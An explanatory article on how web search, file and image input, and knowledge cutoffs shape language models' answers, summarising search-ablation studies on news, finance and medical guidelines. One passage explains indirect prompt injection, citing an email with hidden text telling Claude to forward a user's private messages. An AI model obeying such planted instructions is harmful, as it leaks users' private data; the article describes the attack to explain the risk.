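# Web Access, Tools and Image Input in Language Models: Effects on Up-to-Date Answers and on Safety Review

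## What a language model can reach: training data, web search, files and images

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts well. The parameters then stay fixed until the developer releases another version. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chat assistants surround the model with software that can give it material from outside its training data, such as web search results, an uploaded contract or a photograph.

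The information that software passes to a model varies between products and between settings within a product. Two people can ask the same model the same question and get different answers because only one of them had web search on. A *configuration* is a model together with the tools, input types, instructions and safeguards it runs with. Users always interact with a configuration, and test scores and safety reviews also describe one, even when a results table lists only the model's name. The configuration matters most where facts change and mistakes have serious consequences, as with drug labels, tax rules, court decisions and share prices. It also matters for safety, because a model that can open web pages takes in text that strangers wrote.

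### Where the training data ends

Text written after a model's training cannot have shaped its parameters. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, and most developers publish one. A model that answers closed-book, from training alone with no search or documents, has no newer information to use.

A single cutoff date describes a model's knowledge only roughly, though. For some of its models, Claude's developer Anthropic has published both the date when the training data ends and an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data ends in July 2025 and the reliable cutoff is January 2025. The two dates likely differ because people keep writing about an event for years, so the last months of the data contain only the first reports. Readers do not always get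 the reliable cutoff, which is the more useful date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for ordinary users, gives July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose reliable cutoff is February 2025. The date can also depend on the subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but says the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains, which it does not specify.

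*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the "effective cutoff" to measure this unevenness. A model's effective cutoff for a given resource, such as Wikipedia or a tax code, is the date of the version that the model matches most closely. The researchers collected monthly versions of the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and computed each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word), so a low value means the model predicts the text well. The month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff.

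The training data of the RedPajama models included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but their perplexity was lowest for text from around mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. This is partly because many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a 2023 crawl contains many pages unchanged since 2016. The rest of the cause is deduplication software, which misses copies that differ only in a footnote number or some white space. Duplicates can also make a model's effective cutoff later. The Pile, an older training set, includes the March 2020 Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it have an effective cutoff of exactly that month, while those trained on a deduplicated version have an earlier one.

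van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared dates from this method with the actual end of the training data in 13 models, and found them 2.71 years apart on average. Their own probe looks at verb tense (does the model continue "In 2022 there" with "was" or with "will"?) and misses by only 0.85 years. This is less of a refutation than it looks. Cheng and colleagues wanted to know which version of a text dominates in a model, and that can lie years before the last page the model saw. On New York Times articles, which do not come in monthly versions, their method did land near the stated cutoff. Still, nobody should read a perplexity date as a cutoff in the ordinary sense.

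Perplexity also requires access to a model's probabilities, which most companies keep closed. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) therefore test models with questions instead. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and manually selected 1,713 that nobody could have reliably answered before the news broke. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm then searches the grades in date order for abrupt drops in the average. It chooses the break dates that leave the least variation in grades within each period between breaks, with a penalty for every extra break.

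For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. Pęzik and colleagues give OpenAI's declared cutoff as July 2024, but when they asked the model, it answered September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two breaks, a mild one in February 2023 and a collapse in December 2024, close to the January 2025 cutoff that Anthropic declares. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first break may mark the end of an early phase of training. That is possible, but a dozen or more models in their table, from nine developers, break in that month, and it would be odd for nine companies to have kept the same schedule. A change in the questions, or in what crawlers could collect around that time, would also explain it.

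The newest measurements come from *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models without tools on 9,000 multiple-choice finance questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. It fits each model's monthly accuracy with a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau, and defines the boundary as the first month on the low plateau. GPT-6 Astra's boundary is June 2026, which means only that the model may retain some knowledge of May, the month after OpenAI's stated cutoff of 30 April. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, the boundary falls in the stated cutoff month. However, Haiku 5.5's overall date averages over a five-month spread, from March for market movements, through June for industries and supply chains, to August for economic data and policy.

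These dates are less certain for some models than others. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy dropped from 37.0% to 27.2% at its boundary, on questions where guessing scores 25%, and resampling the questions puts the date anywhere from July 2024 to April 2025. A free-answer test shows the boundary more clearly. Given only a company's name and a quarter, GPT-5.6 Sol recalled earnings per share to within a small margin 87% of the time for results published before its decline began, and 31% of the time for results published after the boundary.

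A model cannot reliably tell any of this by itself. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that an instruction stating the year changes the year a model gives when asked in 94.6% of trials, but changes the year its verb tenses imply in only 1.7%. Telling a model today's date lets it warn that its knowledge may be old, but does not supply newer facts. Models often give no such warning. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood need intervention, it answered from older, less strict American standards and expressed no doubt, although the European Union had made that value its limit in February 2024.

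### How a search result gets into the answer

Retrieval means fetching outside text, from the web or a document store, and placing it in the model's input. The model produces only tokens, so it starts a search by writing a request that other software carries out.

The software around a language model adds descriptions of the available tools to the model's input. Instead of prose, a model trained to use tools can respond with a formatted tool call that contains the tool's name and a query. The software detects the call, pauses the model, sends the query to a search engine and appends the results to the input. The model then continues from the longer text, either answering or writing another query. In Anthropic's version, Claude determines from the prompt when to search, the company's servers run the searches, and the cycle can repeat several times within one request. The model may fail to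 search when it needs to, because a question can depend on the date without appearing to.

A search engine typically returns a list of titles and addresses, each with a snippet, the short extract that the engine shows for a page. A model can answer from snippets alone. To get the full page, it has to make another request, usually with a different tool, and a product may offer search without that tool. Some products send longer extracts from the start or filter the results. Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, for example, let Claude write and run a small program that discards irrelevant results before they reach its context, which is everything the model processes at one time and is limited in size. A decisive sentence can therefore be lost at several stages, and readers cannot tell from a citation whether the model had the whole page or two lines of it.

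In the context, the text of a web page sits beside the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the model's own earlier output. The model processes all of it as one sequence of tokens, using the same computation for each token. A conventional database program can keep commands and customer data in separate channels, so that nothing a customer types will run as a command, but a language model has only one channel. Developers insert markers that show where a tool result begins and ends, and they train the model to treat the text between them as information only. That training works to a degree, but it is a learned habit and can fail. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which someone plants instructions in content that a model will read. Anthropic (2026) describes an email with hidden text that tells Claude to forward the user's private messages.

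### Photographs, documents and screens

A multimodal model accepts images, audio or video as well as text. In the usual design for images, software resizes the picture and cuts it into small square patches. A second neural network, the image encoder, turns each patch into a list of numbers in the same form the model uses for tokens. These lists join the sequence along with the words of the question, and the model treats them much as it treats text. The model reads any writing in the picture from these patches, without a separate text-recognition step. If resizing shrinks the writing to a few pixels, it becomes too small to read, but the model may still produce a plausible guess at what it said.

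Software can give a language model a PDF as extracted text or as page images. Extracting the text takes little compute and is exact for ordinary prose, but it scrambles some tables, loses charts, and gets nothing from a scan unless a character-recognition program runs first. Rendering every page as an image and passing it to the encoder keeps the layout but uses many more tokens. Some products do both. With long documents, many products split the text into passages, index them, and give the model only those that resemble the question. A user who uploads a 400-page manual may assume that the model has received all of it, even if it has received only six paragraphs.

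A browser agent is a model that reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing and submitting. The software gives the model a view of the page, carries out the action the model writes, and then gives it a new view, repeating these steps as needed. The view may be the page's plain text, which leaves out most of the buttons. It may instead be the accessibility tree, the structured list of headings, links, buttons and form fields that browsers build for blind users' screen readers. The tree gives each element a name the agent can use to act on it, but it omits anything the page draws as a picture and can include text that sighted visitors never see. The view may also be a screenshot, on which the agent picks coordinates to click. A screenshot shows what a person would see, so it leaves out everything below the edge of the window. Many agents combine two of these views.

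OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, was an early system of this sort. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to operate a text-only browser, with commands to search, follow links and quote passages. ChatGPT came out a year later with no web access. OpenAI gave paying users browsing in the spring of 2023, withdrew it in July because it sometimes displayed paywalled pages, and restored it in September, when it also announced image input. Search reached ChatGPT's free users in the winter of 2024–25, and during 2025 several companies began selling browser agents to the public. By September 2026, Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* supported web search, reading from a given address, file search, code execution and computer use as separate features.

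### A pharmacist's question in four configurations

A pharmacist sends an assistant a photograph of a drug's box and asks whether the label, meaning the prescribing information that the regulator approves, has changed. Suppose the manufacturer added a warning in August 2026, and the model's effective cutoff for drug labels is sometime in 2025.

In a text-only configuration, the model never receives the photograph because the product rejects or drops it. If the pharmacist has not typed the drug's name, the model cannot identify the drug. If she has, it can describe the label from its training data, but that description may well blend several past versions, for the same reasons as with Wikipedia. It has no information about August, so it cannot tell whether the label has changed. "I am not aware of any changes" would be true either way, but a busy reader will take it to mean that there were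 none.

Search alone can, in principle, solve the part about August, because the regulator's database carries the current label with its revision date and the model can open it. But a common generic drug has many manufacturers, each with its own label, and the model can identify the box on the counter only from what the pharmacist types. If she leaves out the maker and the strength, the model may find a real change in the wrong product's label.

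Image input without web search is the more misleading of the two. The model can correctly report the name, strength, manufacturer and perhaps the product code from the box, but it then answers the question about changes from its 2025 training data. The accurate first part makes the second seem more reliable than it is. Even a visible mismatch between the box and the label in the training data would settle little, because the model cannot tell which is newer.

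With both web search and image input, the model can read the product code from the photograph, search for it, open the label for that exact product and compare its revision date with the date the pharmacist cares about. Only this setup, of the four, can answer her question. It can also fail in more ways, by misreading a digit, reading only a search snippet, or opening an outdated copy of the label on another website. It still can't read the side of the box that faced away from the camera.

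The model can be the same in all four cases. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text input, image input and tool use for every current Claude model, and adds that an administrator can disable web search for a whole organisation. Web search can also depend on where a customer buys access. Anthropic offered it for Claude Mythos Preview through its own service, Microsoft's and Google's, but not through Amazon's. Standing instructions also affect answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing political views in 41.4% of test answers when Anthropic ran it with no added instructions, and in 60.2% with the instructions used on claude.ai. Some limits do come from the model, since no setting can let a model without an image encoder take in a photograph or add a skill that the model did not gain in training. But in 2026 products, a missing input is usually due to the configuration, so an assistant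 that could not read the pharmacist's box may be running on a model that can.

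## Experiments that switch web search on and off

Researchers can test configurations like the pharmacist's by asking a model hundreds of questions, each once with web search and once without, and comparing the scores. This is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component or input and measures the change. The model, the questions and the marking stay the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from search.

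### Same-day news

News suits this kind of test because no model can have learned today's events in training. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models for 14 days in February 2026 on stories that the BBC had just published. Each day the Stanford-led team took the top fifteen stories from each of six BBC services: English (for the United States and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the six models tested, turned them into 25 questions per service each day, or 2,100 in total. Each question asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and offered one correct answer and four plausible wrong ones.

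With their developers' own search tools switched on, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, so its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4 is too small to mean much. These are high scores. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test built from weekly news quizzes, the best systems with retrieval reached about 60% in 2022 and the low 80s in 2024, though the questions were of a different kind.

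The main ablation covered the 350 questions from the US and Canada service. The models answered 51–61% correctly without search and 89–97% with it, except GPT-4o mini, which scored 74% with search. Grok 4's errors rose most when search was removed, from 0.8 to 12.2 a day out of 25 questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 31 percentage points, partly because its score with search was the lowest of the five.

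A model without search gets more than half of today's news questions right, partly because new stories contain many old facts. One question from 14 February asked which part of the Indian government houses the country's foreign intelligence agency, a fact found in encyclopedias years earlier. The models could also guess.

A standard correction estimates how much of a score comes from guessing. Suppose a model can answer a fraction *k* of the questions without guessing and picks at random among the five options on the rest. Its expected score is then *k* + 0.2(1 − *k*). The average score without search was about 57%, which implies that the models could answer about 46% of the questions without guessing. The correction also makes the effect of search look larger, because guessing raises low scores more than high ones. Grok 4's score with search falls only from 97% to 96%, while its score without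 search falls from 51% to 39%, so the difference grows from 46 points to about 57.

The formula assumes that a model either has learned an answer or guesses blindly, but models often have partial knowledge. If a model can rule out two options whenever it has not learned the answer, it guesses right a third of the time, and the same 57% implies that it had learned only a little over 35% of the answers. Plausible wrong options can instead make the formula understate what a model has learned. When one of them is a figure that used to be correct, a model working from old data will choose it and do worse than chance.

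A smaller experiment suggests that the first problem is the bigger one. Suzgun and colleagues ran the questions from one day, 6 April 2026, with and without the five options, keeping search on both times. Across 850 paired answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70–71% without, depending on which of three models did the grading (one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, was also among the six tested). The loss ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. Correcting for blind guessing only lowers the 86.9% to about 84%, so the options must have helped in other ways. On a question about gun licences in British Columbia, for example, GPT-5 worked out a rate of about 6,050 per 100,000 people and correctly chose the nearest option, 6,240. Part of the loss also comes from the marking, because the graders counted "I could not find this" as wrong.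 Even so, 46% is probably too high an estimate of what the models knew without search.

The ablation is good evidence about cause because the researchers changed only one thing. It does not establish how much search helps the people who use these products, because the test conditions differed from ordinary use. The researchers wrote the date into every question, phrased it precisely and told the models to cite sources. They also sent the questions through the developers' programming interfaces, which lack some of the instructions and settings of the consumer apps. Real users ask vaguer questions, may have search switched off without realising it, and sometimes open the source to check. The size of the effect also depends on the questions, and a set with more encyclopedia facts would have shown a smaller effect.

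### The errors that remain

With search on, 1,497 answers across the six models and languages were still wrong. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort these errors by cause and took the majority vote. In 38.8% of cases the answering model had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had found a source on the right topic that gave different details. Together these retrieval failures make up 71.5% of the errors. Only 3.3% came from misreading a correct source, and 8.2% from following the model's own reasoning over the source.

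Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is retrieval, not reasoning. That is broadly right, but the two are hard to separate. As they acknowledge, the model itself writes the search query and often chooses which result to rely on. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. Some of the "errors" are just disagreements with the BBC. Asked for the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*, Grok 4 took the figures for each season from Wikipedia, computed a weighted average of 4.95 million and answered five million. The answer was marked wrong because the BBC had written "about six million".

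Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other five services. Because the models write fluent Hindi, Suzgun and colleagues looked at what the models had retrieved. They found that for Hindi questions the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the researchers' own summary, describes a question about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the model found the widely repeated figure of 10–12% on an English-language shipping site and answered 10%.

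The ablation supports this explanation. Without search, the models scored about 60% on the Hindi questions, no worse than in English, but search improved their Hindi scores less. For GPT-5, it added only 15 points in Hindi, against 31 in English. The gap may also have widened because BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, which the models found harder in every language, and because all the queries came from servers in the United States, where search engines may favour English pages. Suzgun and colleagues compared stories on the same topic and found that scores were still lower in Hindi. They did not repeat the test from servers in India.

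The models did much worse when a question contained a mistake. The researchers changed one fact in each question about four days of US and Canada stories and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", so random choice would score 17%. One question named the Heritage Foundation as the source of an estimate that 53% of a policy programme was under way, but the BBC had named the Center for Progressive Reform. Four models that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions fell to 70% (Grok 4), 55% (Gemini 3 Pro), 46% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 19% (GPT-5).

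These low scores partly reflect strict marking. An assistant that answered "53%, but the estimate came from a different group" would have served the user well, but 53% counts as the wrong option. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the false premise 78% of the time and still scored only 46%. Strict marking doesn't explain the low score of GPT-5, which pointed out the mistake in 36% of cases and went along with it in the other 64%. The test gave each model 100 questions, all in English and all altered on purpose. The results show that search does not protect against a wrong premise, but they don't measure how often ordinary users supply one.

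### Whether a model searches when it needs to

In most products, the model decides whether to search. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, measured that decision in four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The current version reports tests from August 2026, which used two sets of questions and allowed the models up to two searches per question without telling them to search.

The static set has 783 questions about facts from specific dates before the models' knowledge cutoffs, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996. Each model answered these both with search off and with search on. The dynamic set has 288 present-tense questions, such as who runs a certain company now, and the answer to each had changed since the latest cutoff. Kale ran this set only with search on, because training data alone could not supply the answers.

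| Model | Static set, search off | Static set, search on | Dynamic set, search on | Dynamic questions for which it searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 93.9% |

Search helped even with facts old enough to be in the training data, adding 14–15 points for the two larger models and 32–33 for the two smaller ones. Search can help with these facts because a model cannot always reproduce a fact that appears in its training data, especially if few pages mention it.

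On the dynamic set, the models failed to search for 6–12.5% of the questions and got all of those wrong. This is a weakness, since words like "current" in the questions strongly hinted that a search was needed. But these questions account for only about a fifth to two fifths of each model's wrong answers, and the models gave the rest after searching.

Two people then sorted a sample of these failed searches by hand. Most involved either a poor query or a source that was outdated or otherwise inadequate. The model had found the right information and failed to use it in at most 17% of the sample. When asked who headed the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, the model searched for "OKF CEO", without the year, and named a later chief executive. This pattern matches the one in the news study, and the evidence is somewhat firmer because people did the sorting.

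Kale also tested the models without letting them decide whether to search. A separate program sent every dynamic question to Google, had the model under test summarise the titles and snippets of the top two results, and gave it that summary as context. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. Searching every time must explain some of the improvement, but the gains of 19–25 points were more than the missed searches could account for. Google may have returned better results than the developers' tools, or the original question may have made a better query than the one the model would have written. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it cannot separate their effects. It does show that the answers were easy to find, often without opening a page.

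The figures in *Look It Up* are also hard to reconcile with Kale's claim that search made the models systematically overconfident, which is based on how confident they said they were. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time on the static set with search, so even if it had claimed complete certainty every time, its average confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by only 9.3 points. Kale's table puts the average mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy at 17 points. Either much of that mismatch is underconfidence or the table contains an error, and the other three models' figures have the same discrepancy.

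### What models claim to know

A model that could identify exactly what it learned in training would search only when necessary. Financial researchers want this ability for another reason. They often backtest forecasting methods, meaning they test them on past data, and the test is invalid if the outcome was in the model's training data. Some therefore ask the model what it learned, or instruct it to answer as if the date were earlier.

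Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, checked whether either precaution works. They collected 2,226 dated American facts from 1999 to 2026, covering monthly economic figures, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. In one task, the model had to pick the right value, usually from four. In another, each value appeared twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value". The models had no search or other tools. The researchers measured knowledge only on the 1,340 facts that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's number.

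GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of these facts but claimed to know only 38%, a share that Qian and colleagues computed over the full set. Random choice would score about 27%. With the same correction for guessing as before, 76% correct means about 67% known, which is still well above 38%. GPT-5 was right on 95% of the values it claimed to know, but also on 61% of those it claimed not to know. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then "guessed" $55.51, which was correct to the cent.

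Some of this may not be hidden knowledge. People can often recognise a name on a list that they could not have recalled, and a model given four prices may likewise assign one a higher probability without being able to produce it unprompted. "I do not know this value" could then be a fair description. The distinction doesn't matter for backtesting, since the outcome has leaked either way. It does matter for search, because a user who asks for a share price doesn't supply a list of options, and a model that is unsure of the exact figure is right to look it up.

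The opposite error, overconfidence, is more dangerous for anyone who wants current information. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but its responses still indicated that it could answer until early 2023, seven quarters longer. Two small Qwen models indicated that they could answer for about 70% of the facts and got only 36–37% right. An overconfident model may not search when it needs to, and users may not request a search because its answers sound certain.

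Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date cut its claims of knowing the outcome from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Van Adrichem and colleagues saw something similar with verb tenses, where an instruction changed the date a model stated but almost nothing else about its behaviour. Developers' standing instructions can also influence these claims. Suzgun and colleagues compared the instructions that two companies publish for their consumer products. Grok's developer described its knowledge as continuously updated, with "no strict knowledge cutoff". Claude's developer named a cutoff and told the model to warn users that its information might be old and to suggest turning on web search.

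### Outdated answer keys and superseded guidelines

These experiments need a correct and current answer key. If the key is outdated, a model that searches and finds the new answer is marked wrong, and one that repeats the old answer from its training is marked right, so the comparison understates the benefit of search. The news study avoided this problem by using each day's stories, and Kale checked the dynamic answers in August 2026, but many widely used tests have fixed keys.

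Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five such tests, released between 2017 and 2023. They selected the questions whose answers change over time and looked up the current answers with an automated search system. By July 2025, 24% to 64% of the answer keys for those questions differed from what the system found. The answer key for one test, SelfAware, still listed China as the world's most populous country, although India has since overtaken it.

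The 64% at the top of that range is doubtful. It comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2019. Random guessing would disagree with the answer key about half the time, and it is hard to believe that nearly two thirds of the true answers have changed in six years. In a manual check, about one in ten of the system's answers did not match the evidence it had retrieved, which is too few to explain the figure. The way the system handled yes-or-no questions may explain it. The figures for the other four tests, 24–37%, are more believable, but they apply only to the time-sensitive questions in each test.

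Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the answer key was out of date. Across eight models, all of them small and now old, this happened on 8–24% of the time-sensitive questions. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate on four of the five tests. None of the models had web search. A model with search should give the current answer more often, so it would probably lose more points under an outdated key.

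This difficulty is more serious in medicine, because a doctor may act on a recommendation that was right a few years ago but no longer is. It also takes care to decide whether a newer recommendation replaces an older one. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) pairs the two only if both concern the same disease, group of patients, stage of illness and decision. For example, a recommendation on complicated diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, is not paired with one on draining a pelvic abscess, even though diverticulitis can lead to such an abscess.

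Without such care, a test can make a model appear to have knowledge it lacks. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), GPT-4o sometimes followed guidelines published after the model's release in May 2024. The researchers read 20 of these cases and found that some new guidelines kept recommendations from the previous edition, while other recommendations, such as treating the patient with empathy, could be followed without the new document. Similarly, old facts in new stories raised the no-search scores on the BBC questions.

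*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) has the medical design closest to a search ablation. It tests models under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model receives only the clinical topic and must give the current recommendation. In the second, it also receives the earlier recommendation and its year, which tests whether a dated document prompts it to update the advice or to repeat it. In the third, it receives the earlier recommendation and supporting evidence from the updated guideline, but not the new recommendation. This condition, which the main analyses use, resembles a search that always finds the right page. Poor retrieval therefore cannot explain the "systematic failures" in the title, since models sometimes failed to revise the advice even when they had the right evidence.

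Outdated advice can also be hard to spot. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on cancer treatment, describes models that defend an outdated recommendation with evidence that was valid under the earlier guideline. A doctor who looked up that evidence would find it was real, and might not think to check whether the guideline had changed.

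## Why models with search still give outdated answers: controlled experiments

Poor retrieval caused most of the errors in the BBC news experiment, but a model can also give an outdated answer when the current one is among its search results. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) of Imperial College London studied this problem using 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026. None of the models tested had a reported training cutoff later than that date, so training should have supplied only the old values. Sixty-two of the facts are new clauses in drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which the researchers found by comparing each label with its last version from before the cutoff. The rest concern company finances and stock listings (52), athletes' transfers (47), deaths (43), changes of senior company officers (13) and new classifications of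 chemicals by cancer risk (8).

GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, correctly answered 24 (23.3%) of the 103 closed-book questions it did not decline. A model can evidently guess some of the new values, but not most.

### Answering from snippets

The researchers first tested Luna with OpenAI's own live web search. Luna searched in all 1,747 runs on changed facts, but in 53.6% of them it answered from snippets without opening a page. One prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna ran one search for Chriss's name, restricted to PayPal's website, and received 18 results. It opened none of them and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on the company's site. The query probably contributed to the mistake, because searching for a person's name with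 a job title tends to return pages that connect the two, and the restriction to one site excluded news reports of the change.

Live results vary from one search to the next, which makes models hard to compare. For a second test, Walters and colleagues therefore saved a list of ten results for each of 223 facts and gave every model the same lists, whatever query it wrote. Every list included the page with the correct answer, which the researchers inserted in the 62 cases where the search engine had not ranked it in the top ten.

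| Configuration | Correct answers to open questions | Runs in which it opened no page (all question types) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, live search | 188 of 201 (93.5%) | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, saved results | 179 of 195 (91.8%) | 9.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 201 of 213 (94.4%) | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 159 of 172 (92.4%) | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 165 of 173 (95.4%) | 7.9% |
| gemma-4-31b | 160 of 174 (92.0%) | 64.6% |
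| gemma-4-31b with reasoning | 163 of 182 (89.6%) | 56.5% |
| qwen3-8b | 133 of 155 (85.8%) | 76.0% |

The seven configurations with saved results correctly answered 85.8–95.4% of the open questions they did not decline. Leaving out declined questions again favours cautious models. The small gpt-oss-20b has the highest percentage, but GLM-5.3-Flash gave 36 more correct answers.

Across these seven configurations, models gave outdated answers in 6.4% of runs in which they opened no page and in 1.3% of runs in which they cited a page they had opened. This difference alone does not prove that opening pages prevents errors, because the models decided when to open one. The weakest model, qwen3-8b, also opened the fewest pages, so some of the difference may come from the model rather than from opening pages. The table also shows that Gemma-4-31b opened no page in nearly two thirds of its runs but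 was about as accurate as gpt-oss-120b, which almost always opened one. Luna went from 53.6% with live search to 9.9% with the saved results, so how much a model reads also depends on the search tool.

Whether a snippet is enough depends largely on the subject. Walters and colleagues checked the search results for the old and current values of each fact. For about 90% of the finance facts and deaths, at least one snippet gave the current value. This may be why Kale's separate search program did so well with only two snippets per question. For athletes, a snippet gave the new club in 72% of cases and the old club in 70%, which means many lists of results contained both. The open models' snippet-only answers about athletes were outdated 20.2% of the time. For drug labels, snippets contained the new clause in only 8% of cases. A model that assists a pharmacist without opening the label will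 therefore usually miss the change, even if it searches well.

### Citations that contradict the answer

When the researchers asked for a source, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers (81.8%) but only 6 of 694 current ones (0.9%). They counted a citation as contradictory only after a person had read it.

Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, because a page with the current value contradicts an outdated answer and agrees with a current one. Most of the outdated answers linked to a page with the current value, so a reader who clicked would usually have found the mistake. With only 33 cases, the true share of such answers could be anywhere from about two thirds to nine tenths. The PayPal answer belongs to the smaller group, in which the cited page is also outdated and seems to confirm the error.

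### Putting the page in the prompt

Walters and colleagues tested whether the problem was finding and reading the page. They used 50 claims, each saying that an athlete still played for a former club. They gave the models each claim with no evidence, with the saved search results, and with the athlete's current Wikipedia page already in the prompt. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted the claim. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

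| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

The researchers controlled whether the model received the page, so this comparison is much better evidence of cause. Gemma-4-31b had not opened a page in any of its 14 failures, and none of the 14 recurred when the page's text was in the prompt. But putting the page in the prompt also removes nine other search results, some of which name the old club. The test therefore shows that the errors arose somewhere in finding, choosing and reading the evidence, but not at which step.

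Qwen3-8b benefited less. It accepted only one false claim with no evidence, but 16 with search. Its training data probably did not include the transfers, which were too recent. Every claim in this test was false, so a model that rejects claims or says it cannot verify them will score well even without information about the transfers. Search results that named the old club may have led qwen3-8b to accept the false claims.

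A simpler remedy, repeating the question after the evidence, helped in some cases. In another task, a model had to find the one outdated statement in a list. The researchers reran 157 failures, repeating the full question after each page the model opened. This corrected 41 of them (26%), although rerunning only failures will usually correct a few by chance.

### What happens between the layers

Some models had the right page and still gave the old answer. To see how, Walters and colleagues examined the computation inside three open models. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers it receives from the layer below, and the model converts the last layer's numbers into scores for the possible next tokens. A method called the logit lens applies that same conversion to an earlier layer, which shows roughly which token would have scored highest if the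 model had stopped there. The researchers also used the Jacobian lens, which does the conversion differently.

Each model received two prompts about a player who had changed clubs. Both stated the old club as a known fact and asked for the current club, but only the second included the player's current Wikipedia page. For the footballer Anthony Gordon, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 at qwen3-8b's second-to-last layer and lowered Newcastle United's by 5.96. Qwen3-8b then correctly answered Barcelona, but gpt-oss-20b, given the same prompt, still answered Newcastle.

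When qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b failed, the new club typically scored higher than the old club in part of the upper layers, but the old club scored higher near the end. In gemma-4-31b's failures, the old club's score rose first and stayed higher. In all three models, the page raised the new club's score even when the model failed, so the evidence affected the computation without changing the answer. However, it lowered the old club's score much less than when the model succeeded.

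The researchers read the scores at each layer but changed nothing inside the models, so they cannot say what causes the late reversal or whether blocking it would correct the answer. The failures also cannot be attributed to training data alone overriding the page, because the prompt itself stated the old club.

### When an old page replaces a correct answer

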